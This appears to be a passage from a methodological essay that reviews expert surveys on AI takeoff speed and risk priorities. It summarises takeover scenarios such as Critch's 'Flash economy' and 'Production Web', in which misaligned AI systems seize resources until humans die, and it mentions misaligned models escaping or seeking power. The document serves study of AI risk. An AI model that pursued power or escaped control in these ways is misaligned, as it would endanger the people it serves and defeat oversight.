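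"Brain in a box" is essentially the 2020 survey's "Superintelligence" scenario. It has outer and inner versions, depending on how the system's goals went wrong, but Clarke and Martin doubted that the difference would matter much in practice once the system had a decisive strategic advantage.

In Andrew Critch's "Flash economy", several systems become superintelligent within months, but companies share or leak the key breakthroughs quickly enough that no one system gets far ahead. The systems divide up the Earth and the space above it to avoid fighting one another. People get free housing and food in the first year and depend completely on the machines by the second. Eventually the machines use up things that only humans need, such as drinking water and oxygen. A fast takeoff can therefore leave many winners, even though the gradual takeoff in Kokotajlo's story leaves only one.

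Critch's other story, "Production Web", is close to a slower version of "Flash economy". Companies build AI systems to maximise output, the systems combine into an economy that nobody controls, and humans again die for lack of basic resources, but this time over years. A researcher who stopped expecting fast takeoff could move from one story to the other and still worry about the same risk.

Other scenarios depend more on takeoff speed. "Brain in a box" requires a sudden jump, so a correlation between its rating and answers to a separate takeoff question would be partly true by definition.

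"Fast" in this sense also refers more to sudden jumps in progress than to calendar time. Clarke and Martin class Kokotajlo's story as slow because it has no sudden jump, even though progress in it is much faster than today's.

All seven stories are about misaligned AI, so the taxonomy can't show whether people who expect a slow takeoff worry more about misuse or war. Among the misalignment stories, the slow ones require a lot of human error. In a second essay from 2021, Martin and Clarke pointed out that a fast story requires only a very capable system and no time to respond. A slow story is plausible only if companies and governments have a reason to keep deploying dangerous systems for years, often despite the warning signs from smaller disasters. The usual reason is competition, which has to be especially strong in "Production Web" because the warning signs are obvious.

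A researcher who believes a story of this kind might therefore work on regulation or on agreements between rival companies. Her answers to a survey about funding could suggest that she worries about structural risk, although the catastrophe she fears is a misaligned takeover.

Some researchers also say that their concern doesn't depend on speed. Joe Carlsmith had written a report on AI systems that seek power, and readers discussing the taxonomy wondered which of its seven stories the report covered. He replied that he meant it to cover fast and slow takeoffs, and one system or many, as long as misaligned systems sought power and this led to catastrophe. He added that part of the report was aimed at people who think everything will be fine if nothing like "Brain in a box" happens.

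### How much a fast takeoff favours one winner

In the same discussion, one of the taxonomy's authors considered whether imitation might speed up along with research, which would cancel the leader's extra advantage. The author expected imitation to speed up less than research, so a faster takeoff would make a multipolar outcome less likely, but "by a highly uncertain amount".

The author found it just as unclear how large a lead a winner needs, and gave Hitler as an example. In 1920 he controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, but within about twenty years he had a large state and an army and had started a war that killed tens of millions.

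Two well-informed survey respondents could therefore agree on takeoff speed and reasonably disagree about whether power will end up in one place. That weakens the link between takeoff speed and the scenarios people fear, even apart from their views on alignment or misuse. It is also a reason to ask about speed and the distribution of power in separate questions.

### A questionnaire with speed and risk on the same form

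Kilian, Ventura and Bailey (2022), in *Examining the Differential Risk from High-Level Artificial Intelligence*, asked about takeoff speed and the dominant type of risk separately. These were two of the 14 "dimensions" they used to describe the future of AI, along with others such as how widely advanced AI spreads. Each dimension had three or four possible "conditions", 47 in all by their count. Experts rated how likely each condition was and how much it would affect society and security.

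The team looked for respondents at universities, existential-risk organisations and AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and among machine-learning researchers and defence and intelligence analysts. They also advertised on AI alignment forums. They received 79 completed surveys on likelihood and 42 on impact, which many people found harder to judge. The respondents were a broader group than the one Clarke and his colleagues had questioned in 2020, ranging from people with a basic knowledge of AI safety to people who worked on it. According to Kilian and colleagues, those with only basic knowledge gave somewhat haphazard ratings.

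These are the average ratings, from 0 to 100, for the three dimensions most relevant here. A higher impact rating means more harm.

| Dimension | Condition | Likelihood | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeoff | Slow (decades or longer) | 33 | 20 |
| | Moderate, uncontrolled (months or years) | 55 | 60 |
| | Moderate, competitive (months or years) | 55 | 50 |
| | Fast (minutes to days) | 45 | 88 |
| Spread of AI | Decentralised | 49 | 40 |
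| | Multipolar | 66 | 56 |
| | Centralised | 38 | 75 |
| Dominant risk | Misuse | 62 | 71 |
| | Failures, including misaligned goals | 74 | 68 |
| | Structural | 61 | 58 |

Respondents rated each condition by itself, so the likelihoods aren't ordinary probabilities, and those for the four takeoff speeds add up to 188. Respondents chose from five verbal options, from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and the online form gave two different sets of percentages for them. The instructions also said the project was not a forecast.

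The averages still fit poorly with the common explanation. Respondents thought a multipolar world much more likely than a centralised one, and moderate takeoffs more likely than a fast one, yet they rated failures above both misuse and structural risk as the likely dominant danger. If doubts about a fast takeoff reliably moved people's concern from misalignment to misuse, we would expect misuse to be rated higher. But averages can hide a link, since the people who rated failures highest might also have been the ones who expected a fast takeoff.

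The definitions make any such pattern harder to interpret. The misuse condition began "Alignment is under control", so it measured optimism about alignment as well as fear of criminals and hostile states. The questionnaire classed military escalation as a structural risk. It also described the competitive version of a moderate takeoff as multipolar, which combined two things it was supposed to separate.

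Kilian acknowledged these difficulties in the discussion under his call for participants, *AI Alternative Futures*, where he called the survey "rather ambiguous" and joked that he was getting a PhD in what not to do with surveys. In another appeal, *Scenario Mapping Advanced AI Risk*, he said he had added fuller definitions and changed some of the wording, so early and late respondents may have answered slightly different questions.

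### What happens when the answers are averaged first

Each likelihood form recorded one person's ratings of both the takeoff speeds and the three types of risk, which is nearly all the data a cross-tabulation needs. One could subtract each person's rating for slow takeoff from their rating for fast takeoff, subtract their rating for misuse from their rating for failures, and check whether the two differences rise together across the 79 forms. Kilian and colleagues report no such comparison, because they wanted to build scenarios and didn't need to know which beliefs went together in the same person.

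Their method, general morphological analysis, lists the possible states of every part of a problem and looks at how they combine. As *AI Alternative Futures* explains, the first step was to average everyone's ratings for each condition. The team then gave every pair of conditions a score:

pair score = (average rating of condition 1 + average rating of condition 2) / 2

By this formula, fast takeoff with failures has a likelihood of (45 + 74)/2 = 59.5, and slow takeoff with failures has (33 + 74)/2 = 53.5. For misuse, the figures are 53.5 with a fast takeoff and 47.5 with a slow one. Fast takeoff scores 6 points higher in both cases, and would do so for any risk, because only the takeoff rating changes. The scores would be the same whether all or none of the believers in fast takeoff feared misalignment.

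After removing inconsistent and duplicate pairs, the team had 1,120 left. They sorted these into four groups with similar scores using k-means, a clustering algorithm in which the user chooses the number of groups. They then matched each condition to the group where it scored highest and wrote a story about each group.

The results closely resemble the common explanation. In "Balancing Act", takeoff is slow, AI is decentralised and the main danger is misuse. "Accelerating Change" has a moderate, competitive takeoff, a multipolar world and structural risks. In "Emergence", a fast takeoff happens inside a secretive company or government programme, and the dangers are system failures and AI that seeks power. The fourth story, "Shadow Intelligent Networks", fits less neatly because it has many interacting AI systems spread across networks, yet its primary risk is still misaligned goals.

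These four futures aren't evidence that experts hold linked beliefs, because no respondent had to believe in any of the combinations. The grouping also isn't obvious from the ratings. Misuse had the highest average impact of the three types of risk but appears in the future with the lowest impact.

Kilian and colleagues also calculated correlations, including one of 0.96 between takeoff and technical safety risk. The correlations with takeoff can't show which risk goes with which speed, because they use an average across all the takeoff conditions. Suppose one respondent rates slow takeoff 20, both moderate versions 50 and fast takeoff 80, while another rates slow takeoff 80, the moderate versions 50 and fast takeoff 20. Both have an average of 50 for takeoff, though they expect opposite things.

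Correlations this high would also be surprising if they were between individuals' opinions. The highest in the study, between the dominant type of risk and technical safety risk, is 0.994, and people who answer the same vague question twice on a five-point scale are rarely that consistent. The paper doesn't make clear whether the correlations were calculated across respondents, so it's unsafe to treat them as a measure of how one person's beliefs relate to each other.

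The correlations between individual conditions are more informative, at least in principle. When the team drew them as a network, an algorithm found two "communities". One contains fast takeoff, centralised AI, weak governance, an arms race, arrival within 20 years and influence-seeking AI. The other contains multipolar and decentralised AI, international cooperation and arrival after more than 40 years. Influence-seeking AI is in the same community as fast takeoff, as the common explanation predicts. But so is the arms race, which is supposed to worry people who expect a slow takeoff. None of the three broad types of risk is in either community. The condition for failures, which includes misaligned goals, was one of four that connected the two communities.

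The algorithm seems simply to have separated alarming conditions from reassuring ones. Among the conditions with a published impact rating, all those in the community with fast takeoff scored 53 or more for harm, and all those in the other community scored 56 or less. Fast takeoff and influence-seeking AI may be in the same community only because respondents thought both would be very bad.

Kilian and colleagues published the study in the journal *Futures* in August 2023. They took the modest ratings for fast takeoff and centralised AI as a sign that researchers were losing confidence in the classic account of AI risk. They may be right, but the study collected answers only once, so it can't show a change over time.

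### Bensinger's two questions

A survey from May 2021 has the opposite problem, because its individual answers are public but it had no question about speed. Rob Bensinger of MIRI contacted about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. They were at MIRI, OpenAI, DeepMind, the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), the Center for Human-Compatible AI and the funder Open Philanthropy, or had recently left OpenAI. Forty-four (about 38%) replied, and none gave DeepMind as their employer.

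Bensinger asked for the probability that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been because humanity had not done enough technical AI safety research. He then asked for the probability of the same loss because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended. The median answer was 20% to the first question and 30% to the second, and the means were about 30% and 40%. Answers to each question ranged from about 2% to about 98%.

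Answers differed widely by employer. The five people who named MIRI as their employer answered the second question with figures between 66% and 98%, while the six who named OpenAI gave figures between 2% and 30%. Beliefs about takeoff speed could explain the gap, since belief in a fast takeoff was traditionally associated with MIRI, but so could the fact that MIRI's staff tended to think alignment was very hard. Colleagues also influence each other, and people may choose an employer who already shares their views. The survey had no question about takeoff, so its results can't separate these explanations, and eleven people would be a very small sample for doing so.

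Answers also differed by type of work. The 26 respondents who said they had done a lot of technical safety research, but not governance or strategy work, had a median answer of 35% to the second question. The median was about 17% for the 10 who had done governance or strategy work but not technical research. This fits the pattern from August 2020, when technical people were somewhat more worried about misalignment than policy people.

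Even with a question about takeoff, Bensinger's survey could not have tested whether beliefs about takeoff speed predict risk priorities, because it didn't ask about misuse or war as rival risks. A respondent who answered 10% might have thought that humanity was fairly safe or that dictators were the real danger. The first question could also include some of those risks, since one respondent counted nuclear war and resistance to authoritarianism among the things that a truly massive technical research effort might help with. Because Bensinger removed the names before publishing the answers, nobody can match them with what the same people wrote about takeoff elsewhere.

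The results did show that insiders can misjudge their own field. In 2017, Bensinger had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would put the chance of a disaster from unsolved technical problems above 10%. Of the 19 technical and strategy researchers from those organisations who replied, 11 (about 58%) did. He thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the result cast some doubt on his original claim. The common explanation of the field's priorities is based largely on similar impressions from insiders.

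### Funding priorities, with timelines but no takeoff

The survey from these years that came closest to measuring priorities was Rethink Priorities' *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, which Open Philanthropy commissioned. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities contacted 229 people it expected to know about AI governance from a long-term perspective, and 107 (47%) replied.

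Respondents said how they would feel about funding for each of 53 "intermediate goals", which were meant to be more specific than "reduce existential AI accident risk" but broader than a single project. They could also suggest their own goals. The survey asked them to describe their "theory of victory", the main plan by which humanity might get through the development of advanced AI with good long-term results. Respondents also estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive.

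The survey asked the same people about their timelines and their priorities. Rethink Priorities does not list takeoff speed among the survey's topics. An analyst could check whether people who expected transformative AI soon wanted to fund different things from people who expected it late, but a difference would not show that views on takeoff speed contributed to it.

The theories of victory might contain some clues about respondents' views on takeoff speed. A plan that relies on a decade of treaty negotiations after the first transformative systems appear makes little sense to someone who expects a fast takeoff. But many answers would be impossible to classify, because a plan to solve alignment beforehand suits a fast takeoff and is also compatible with a slow one.

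It is also hard to tell from respondents' funding preferences which scenarios they feared. Better computer security at AI companies, for example, would make it harder for a hostile state to steal a model and might make it harder for a misaligned model to escape. Two people could support it equally strongly for different reasons. All 53 goals also concerned AI governance, so the ratings don't show how respondents would have divided money between governance and technical alignment research.

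Rethink Priorities kept the survey results in a separate folder, open at first to people who requested access and later to anyone with the link. A co-author later warned that the survey predated ChatGPT's release, and that readers might notice some odd omissions because the policy landscape had changed so much since.

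## 2016 to 2023: the AI Impacts surveys of machine-learning authors

The surveys above reached between 44 and 107 people each, many of whom already worked on AI risk. People who publish machine-learning research are a far larger group, and several surveys have asked them about both takeoff speed and the dangers of AI. Most of them don't work on safety, so their answers can't directly explain the safety field's priorities, but they can help test the reasoning behind the common explanation. If a fast takeoff is a good reason to fear misaligned AI, people who expect one should tend to fear misaligned AI more, whether or not they work on safety.

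### "Less than 30 years"

In an early survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) used a short questionnaire in 2012 and 2013 to ask four groups of experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence, which risks they saw in it and how fast they thought it would develop. The experts expected superintelligence less than 30 years after high-level machine intelligence.

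We can learn little from that answer about how fast a takeoff respondents expected. A takeoff of less than 30 years could take one week or 29 years, a range that runs from Bostrom's fast takeoff to the lower end of his slow one. Two experts could agree on "less than 30 years" and still disagree about whether a second project would have time to catch up with the first. Müller and Bostrom also asked about a two-year period, and the median respondent gave a 10% chance that machines would greatly surpass humans within two years of reaching human level, compared with a 75% chance within thirty. AI Impacts later asked about the same two periods.

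### Who answered

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, asking nearly the same questions each time. The survey had 352 respondents in 2016 and 738 in 2022. In 2023, AI Impacts tried to contact everyone who had published at any of six leading AI venues in 2022, and 2,778 people replied, or 15% of those with a working email address. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the peer-reviewed account by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, came out in October 2025 and reports the 2022 and 2023 results together.

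The team offered respondents $50 and told them only that the survey was about the future of AI progress, to avoid hearing mainly from people with strong views on AI risk. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines.

Some AI researchers still thought the results leaned towards alarm. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported their complaints about how the survey framed its questions, and noted that some of AI Impacts' funders promote effective altruism, a movement known for its gloomy view of AI. Grace (2025) answered in *FAQ* that the median respondent put the chance of human extinction or something similarly bad at 5%, and that the median was also 5% among people who had hardly thought about the subject.

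This kind of bias affects a link between two beliefs less than it affects an average. If pessimists were twice as likely to reply as optimists, the average level of worry would be too high, but pessimists who expected a fast takeoff might still differ from other pessimists as they do among researchers as a whole. The link would be distorted if people with a particular combination of beliefs were especially likely to reply, such as those who expected a fast takeoff and feared misaligned AI.

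### Three questions about an intelligence explosion

The surveys defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent who reached this part of the survey saw only one of three questions about what might follow HLMI.

For the first question, respondents said how likely they thought this argument was to be broadly correct: if AI systems do nearly all research and development, their improvements will speed up technological progress, including progress in AI itself, and in less than five years this feedback could make progress more than ten times faster.

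For the second question, respondents assumed that HLMI will exist and estimated the chance that global technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example by a factor of ten, within two years and within thirty years after HLMI arrives. For the third, they made the same assumption and estimated the chance of machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" within the same two periods.

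These are the median answers. The figures for 2016 and 2022 come from the preprint by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024).

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 | Replies in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The explosion argument is broadly correct | 41–60% | 41–60% | 41–60% | 299 |
| Dramatic technological speed-up within 2 years of HLMI | 20% | 20% | 20% | 298 |
| The same within 30 years | 80% | 80% | 80% | 298 |
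| Machines vastly better at all professions within 2 years of HLMI | 10% | 10% | 10% | 282 |
| The same within 30 years | 50% | 60% | 60% | 282 |

Answers to the first question varied widely around the median. In AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), 9% of respondents thought the argument quite likely to be correct, 20% likely, 24% about an even chance, 24% unlikely and 23% quite unlikely. (One chart in the journal version attaches the percentages to the wrong labels, so that "quite likely" appears as 0–20%.) The paper emphasises that a majority, 53% on these figures, gave the argument at least an even chance, but 71% gave it an even chance or less. The question is also partly hypothetical, since a respondent could find the argument convincing and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research and development.

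The third question is closest to takeoff speed because it is about the capability of machines, while the second is about the effect on technology in general. Respondents thought a technological speed-up was more likely than vastly superior machines over both periods, so many of them probably expect AI to transform research before it far outperforms people at everything.

None of the questions isolates a takeoff of days to months. Someone who expects a takeoff to last a week and someone who expects 23 months could both give a high chance to "within two years", although rivals would have far more time to react in the second case. The surveys also start counting at HLMI, when machines already beat human workers at every task, whereas Bostrom measures takeoff from the level of an ordinary adult. Machines might take ten years to get from Bostrom's starting point to HLMI, and the surveys would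 count none of those years. The question also counts machines as vastly better if they are only "vastly cheaper", so a respondent could give a high answer because computing keeps getting cheaper, without expecting machines to become much more intelligent.

### Stable views on takeoff, earlier arrival dates

Only one of the five medians changed between 2016 and 2023, and only by ten percentage points. Expected arrival dates changed much more. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2060 in the 2022 survey and by 2047 in the 2023 survey. Researchers as a group therefore came to expect HLMI 13 years sooner without changing their typical view of what would happen next. This is good but not conclusive evidence that timelines and takeoff speed are separate beliefs. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 10% and 20%, so a median can stay the same while many of the answers around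 it change.

Support for safety research also grew. The share of respondents who thought society should prioritise it more rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. A growing belief in fast takeoff is unlikely to be the reason, because the medians for two years after HLMI were the same in all three surveys. News about AI might have persuaded people, or the mix of respondents might have changed, since the question had only 167 replies in 2016. The group's priorities can evidently change without a visible change in its views on takeoff. These results don't establish whether individuals who expect a fast takeoff have different priorities from their colleagues.

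### Eleven things to worry about

In 2023 AI Impacts added a question about specific risks. It listed eleven scenarios, and 1,345 people said whether each deserved no concern, a little, substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years. The five scenarios with the most "substantial" and "extreme" answers combined were:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information, such as deepfakes | 86% |
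| AI systems manipulate large-scale trends in public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

Two of the other scenarios involve misaligned AI. In one, a powerful AI system has its goals set wrongly and causes a catastrophe. In the other, powerful AI systems pursue the wrong goals and people gradually lose their say in decisions. They ranked seventh and tenth out of the eleven scenarios by share of "extreme concern" answers.

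Grace and colleagues do not give percentages for these two misaligned-AI scenarios, but other figures in the paper and its preprint narrow the range. More than 30% of respondents had substantial or extreme concern about each of the eleven scenarios, and more than half had that level of concern about six of them. The five scenarios in the table are among those six, so at most one of the two misaligned-AI scenarios worried a majority, and at least one worried between 30% and 50%.

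The safety and governance researchers surveyed in 2020 answered very differently, with a median of 50% for the three misalignment scenarios together. The common explanation could account for the contrast, because the typical machine-learning author gives only a 10% chance to vastly superior machines within two years of HLMI. A simpler explanation is that deepfakes already existed in 2023, and people can worry about them without any view on takeoff. Another is that the 2020 survey asked only about existential catastrophes, whereas most of the scenarios on the 2023 list could be serious without threatening humanity's survival.

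Another result suggests that many respondents doubt a different step in the argument, which is that AI will try to gain power. Respondents rated how likely it was that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would have each of eleven traits. Taking actions to gain power was the only trait with a median below "even chance". Someone who expects AI not to seek power has little reason to fear an AI takeover, even if they expect takeoff to last only a week.

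The concern question doesn't distinguish how likely respondents think a scenario is from how bad they think it would be, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Its list of scenarios also leaves out war between states, which the common explanation links to a slow takeoff.

The thirty-year limit can also hide a link between beliefs about takeoff speed and concern about misaligned AI. Suppose a respondent expects HLMI in 2070 and thinks takeoff will then last a week and end in disaster. The concern question only covers the years up to about 2053, so she should report little concern about misaligned AI. The explosion questions have no such limit because they count from HLMI's arrival. A simple comparison would show her expecting a fast takeoff but not fearing misaligned AI, even though her views fit the common explanation. Any test of the link therefore has to account for respondents' timelines.

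### Important is not the same as urgent

Another part of the survey came closer to asking about priorities. It summarised the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI may pursue its stated objective at the expense of things people care about, so that "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want".

Of the respondents who saw the argument, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57% thought the problem was harder than others in AI. But 31% said it was more valuable to work on *today* than other problems in AI, 30% said it was less valuable, and the rest said it was about equal. Many respondents evidently regard misalignment as important without thinking it should come first. Some may expect the work to be easier once researchers can study more advanced systems. Waiting would make sense for someone who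 expects a slow takeoff, since there would be time to do the work later, but the published results don't show whether these respondents expected one.

The question about value had 1,321 replies, nearly as many as the question about eleven concerns, and its wording is closer to the meaning of "prioritise". But it doesn't list other risks for comparison, so a person who answers "less valuable" might prefer to work on another risk, such as misuse, or on something other than risk, such as better speech recognition.

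### How many people answered both

Grace and colleagues publish no comparison between respondents' answers about an intelligence explosion and their answers about the eleven concerns. Such a comparison would have been harder because, to keep the survey short, most questions went to a random subset of respondents. About half the respondents got the concern question, and roughly a ninth got each explosion question.

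If chance alone decided who got which question, and getting one made no difference to getting the other, the expected overlap is easy to work out:

people who answered both = replies to the explosion question × (replies to the concern question / all respondents)

For the question about the explosion argument, this gives an overlap of 299 × 1,345 / 2,778, or about 145 people. The three explosion questions together had 879 replies, which gives an overlap of about 425. For the question about the value of working on Russell's problem, the same calculation gives an overlap of about 142 with the explosion-argument question and about 418 with all three.

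These figures depend on how the survey assigned questions. Grace says respondents moved through a series of stages and received one of the available questions at random at each stage. She describes the draws at different stages as uncorrelated, as the formula requires. But if the explosion questions and the eleven concerns were alternatives at the *same* stage, nobody would have answered both.

The reply counts suggest that they were at different stages. The concern question had 1,345 replies, close to half of all respondents, while 879 is close to a third. The question about whether people will understand the reasons for AI decisions in 2028 had 912 replies, which looks like another third. A two-way split at one stage and a three-way split at another would produce numbers like these, but some uneven splits within a single stage would too, so the overlap of 145 remains an estimate.

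If the 145 people answered like everyone else who got the question, about 42 thought the explosion argument likely or quite likely to be correct, 68 thought it unlikely or quite unlikely, and 35 gave it about an even chance. Comparing 42 people with 68 would reliably detect only a fairly large difference.

It would also provide little evidence about safety researchers. The 10.3% who had thought a great deal about smarter-than-human machines would make up only about 15 of the 145. If the common explanation holds only for people who have followed the arguments closely, including the other 130 could obscure it.

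### A test with the public data

Individual answers from the survey, with names removed, are available on the Open Science Framework, a public repository for research data. In December 2024, AI Impacts also published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of the 2023 survey, with open-source code. Anyone who wants to make the comparison could start with these data and code.

The first step would be to count the people who answered both an explosion question and the concern question. If there are any, the analyst needs a measure of which risks each person puts first. Some people worry about everything, so the measure has to compare each person's concern about misaligned AI with their concern about other risks. One could score the answers from 0 for "no concern" to 3 for "extreme concern", then subtract each person's average score for the two misuse scenarios (dangerous groups and authoritarian rulers)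 from their score for the misaligned-AI catastrophe. A person who marks all three as extreme gets 0, because they have put none of them first. Someone who gives misaligned AI 2 and both misuse scenarios 1 gets +1.

The common explanation predicts higher scores among people who expect a fast takeoff. It also predicts that the difference will be larger for the misaligned-AI scenario about catastrophe than for the one about humans losing their role in decisions. The first involves a single powerful system, much like the classic fast-takeoff story, while the second involves several systems and could unfold over many years. If the difference were the same for both, beliefs about takeoff speed would seem to affect how much people fear misaligned AI but not the form they imagine it taking.

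An analyst could measure beliefs about takeoff speed using respondents' answers for two years after HLMI, but those answers combine beliefs about whether vastly superior machines will appear and how soon. Suppose one respondent gives such machines a 10% chance within two years and 20% within thirty, while another gives 10% and 90%. Their two-year answers are the same, but the first respondent's answers imply that if such machines appear within thirty years, there is an even chance that they will appear within two. The second respondent's answers imply a chance of one in nine. It would be sensible to try both the two-year answer, which shows how seriously someone takes a fast takeoff, and the ratio of the two-year answer to the thirty-year answer, which shows how fast they expect a takeoff to be if it happens.

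Combining the three explosion questions would bring the sample to about 425. A 20% answer means something different for each question, so the analyst could rank people from lowest to highest within each question and then pool the ranks. The drawback is that the three questions don't measure quite the same belief.

The analyst should then check whether any link holds among people with similar timelines. About 62% of respondents gave a forecast for HLMI, so perhaps 90 of the 145 would have one. The analyst should also check how much thought people had given to the subject. Those who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines gave a median 9% chance of human extinction or a similar outcome, compared with 5% for those who had thought little. If the people who had thought a lot also tend to expect faster takeoffs, the two beliefs could go together because both are common among people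 who read about AI risk.

Fixing these choices in advance would be best, because eleven concerns and five takeoff answers make 55 possible pairs. If no real links existed, about three pairs would still pass the usual 5% test of statistical significance by chance.

### All tasks or all jobs

Even a clear result would depend on how the questions were worded, because wording strongly affected this survey's forecasts. Some respondents were asked about HLMI, when machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others about the full automation of labour, when machines can do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Although an occupation is largely a collection of tasks, the 2023 forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI by 2047 and of full automation only by 2116, 69 years later. In 2022 the gap was 104 years.

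Grace and colleagues don't know why respondents expected full automation later than HLMI. Only the people asked about HLMI were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about full automation first had to consider particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon, and then name one that would be among the last to be automated. Imagining in detail how a machine would do a surgeon's job may make full automation seem further off.

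The gap also affects the takeoff questions, because they measure time from HLMI. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at all professions within thirty years of HLMI. Machines that good would be able to automate all professions, so that ability should arrive no later, yet the other group's forecast put it 69 years after HLMI. The medians come from different people and can't be added together, but they are hard to reconcile. A question about the time from full automation to vastly superior machines might have produced much higher probability estimates for the first two years.

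Readers can also get the starting point wrong. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, cites the gap of more than 69 years as a warning about framing. But it describes HLMI as machines that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, a much lower threshold than the survey's. A takeoff measured from that threshold would start earlier and probably last longer, even if the forecaster's beliefs about AI were the same.

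The survey's questions about extinction show a similar effect. One group of respondents estimated the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power. Another estimated the chance that this would happen because humans were unable to control advanced AI. The second event is a special case of the first, so it can't be more likely, but its median estimate was 10%, against 5% for the broader event, and its mean was 19.4%, against 16.2%. Naming a cause seems to make the outcome easier to imagine. This is a serious problem for comparing risks, because describing misaligned AI vividly and misuse blandly could produce a difference in estimates unrelated to what respondents believed beforehand.

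A cross-tabulation can still be useful when question wording affects the answers. If a wording raises everyone's answers by about the same amount, respondents who expect a fast takeoff will still be distinguishable from the rest. A link between takeoff beliefs and risk priorities would be much more convincing if it appeared with all three questions about an intelligence explosion than if it appeared with only one.

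### The 2024 survey

AI Impacts has since released the results of its 2024 survey as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. Its main value for studying the link between beliefs about takeoff speed and risk priorities could be its extra respondents, since the surveys before 2023 didn't include the list of eleven concerns and so can't add anyone who answered both sets of questions. If AI Impacts kept the same questions, divided them among respondents in the same proportions and released the individual answers, the 2024 survey would add about 80 people to the 145 and about 240 to the 425.

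## 2022 to 2025: studies of what divides experts on AI risk

The surveys described so far asked people what they believed about AI. From 2022 onwards, several researchers studied why experts disagree, and beliefs about takeoff speed appear in some of their results. But most of these studies address disagreement about *whether* AI is dangerous, while the common explanation of the safety field's priorities is about *which* danger comes first.

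Suppose Ana gives an AI catastrophe a 20% chance and Ben gives it 0.1%, but both think the most likely cause is a misaligned takeover. They disagree about how dangerous AI is but agree about which danger is most likely. Carla also says 20% but thinks the most likely cause is war, so she agrees with Ana about how dangerous AI is but not about the most likely danger. Beliefs about takeoff speed might explain Ben's low estimate without explaining why Carla fears war, since people who expect slow change may think there will be time to fix whatever goes wrong.

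### Experts against superforecasters

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which specialists and "superforecasters" (generalists skilled at prediction) estimated the risks from various threats to humanity and tried to persuade each other. The median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2100 and a 3% chance of extinction, compared with 2.13% and 0.38% for the median superforecaster. Experts were also more pessimistic about nuclear weapons and engineered diseases, but the gap was much wider for AI. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

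Scott Alexander suggested this was because many participants had hardly encountered the arguments about extinction before, and a couple of months of debate alongside a dozen other questions was too little time to absorb them. If he was right, the important difference between the groups was what they had read.

### What people had heard of

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) directly measured what divides experts on AI risk. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The rest included about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts and some safety researchers from a Cambridge fellowship programme, which also funded the study. About 10% (111 people) replied, and 87 of them reached the final third of the questionnaire.

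Field reports that 66.3% of respondents were academics, 16.3% worked in industry and 9.3% were safety researchers. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people but not 111, and the safety researchers' average answers are all multiples of one-seventh, so their results seem to come from only seven or eight people.

Respondents rated their familiarity with four ideas from machine learning and four from AI safety. One of the safety ideas was instrumental convergence, the tendency of agents with very different goals to pursue the same subgoals, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew little more than the name. Only 47% knew even the alignment problem well or fairly well.

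They also rated nine statements about AI, and Field found that the answers formed two "world views". In the first, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always turn off, and talk of catastrophe is overblown. In the second, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself, and technical researchers should worry about catastrophe. People who wanted AGI built soon leaned towards the first view.

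The two camps may be less distinct than their names suggest. Field inferred them from correlations between answers, but the same correlations would appear if opinions varied along a single scale from relaxed to alarmed, with most people near the middle. The average respondent was close to neutral on whether AI will be a mere tool and on whether people overstate the catastrophic risks.

None of the nine statements concerns takeoff speed or AI that improves itself. The closest, "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about", is about timelines, and 42% agreed with it. Field's analysis therefore could not have detected a divide over takeoff speed. Only one written comment links speed to a type of harm. Asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent named the idea that it comes from rogue AI, and said the real danger is "slow structural harms to society" that build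 up.

Familiarity correlated weakly with concern. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and agreeing that people overstate catastrophic risks was −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The gap looks larger for scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are more capable than their supervisors. Only 15% of those who knew the idea well or fairly well thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, against 41% of the rest. But only about 25 people knew it that well. If they included all seven or eight safety researchers, who work on these risks professionally, much of the gap could be due to them.

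Causation could also run the other way, because worried people have more reason to read about AI safety. Field had respondents read a short passage and then rate the statements again. Some read a warning from Stuart Russell or an excerpt from *Situational Awareness*, while others read a news article that didn't mention AGI or existential risk. Opinions hardly changed with any of the passages. This counts against the idea that sceptics need only hear the argument once, but reading a short passage is much less exposure than spending years in the field.

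### Why familiarity competes with takeoff speed
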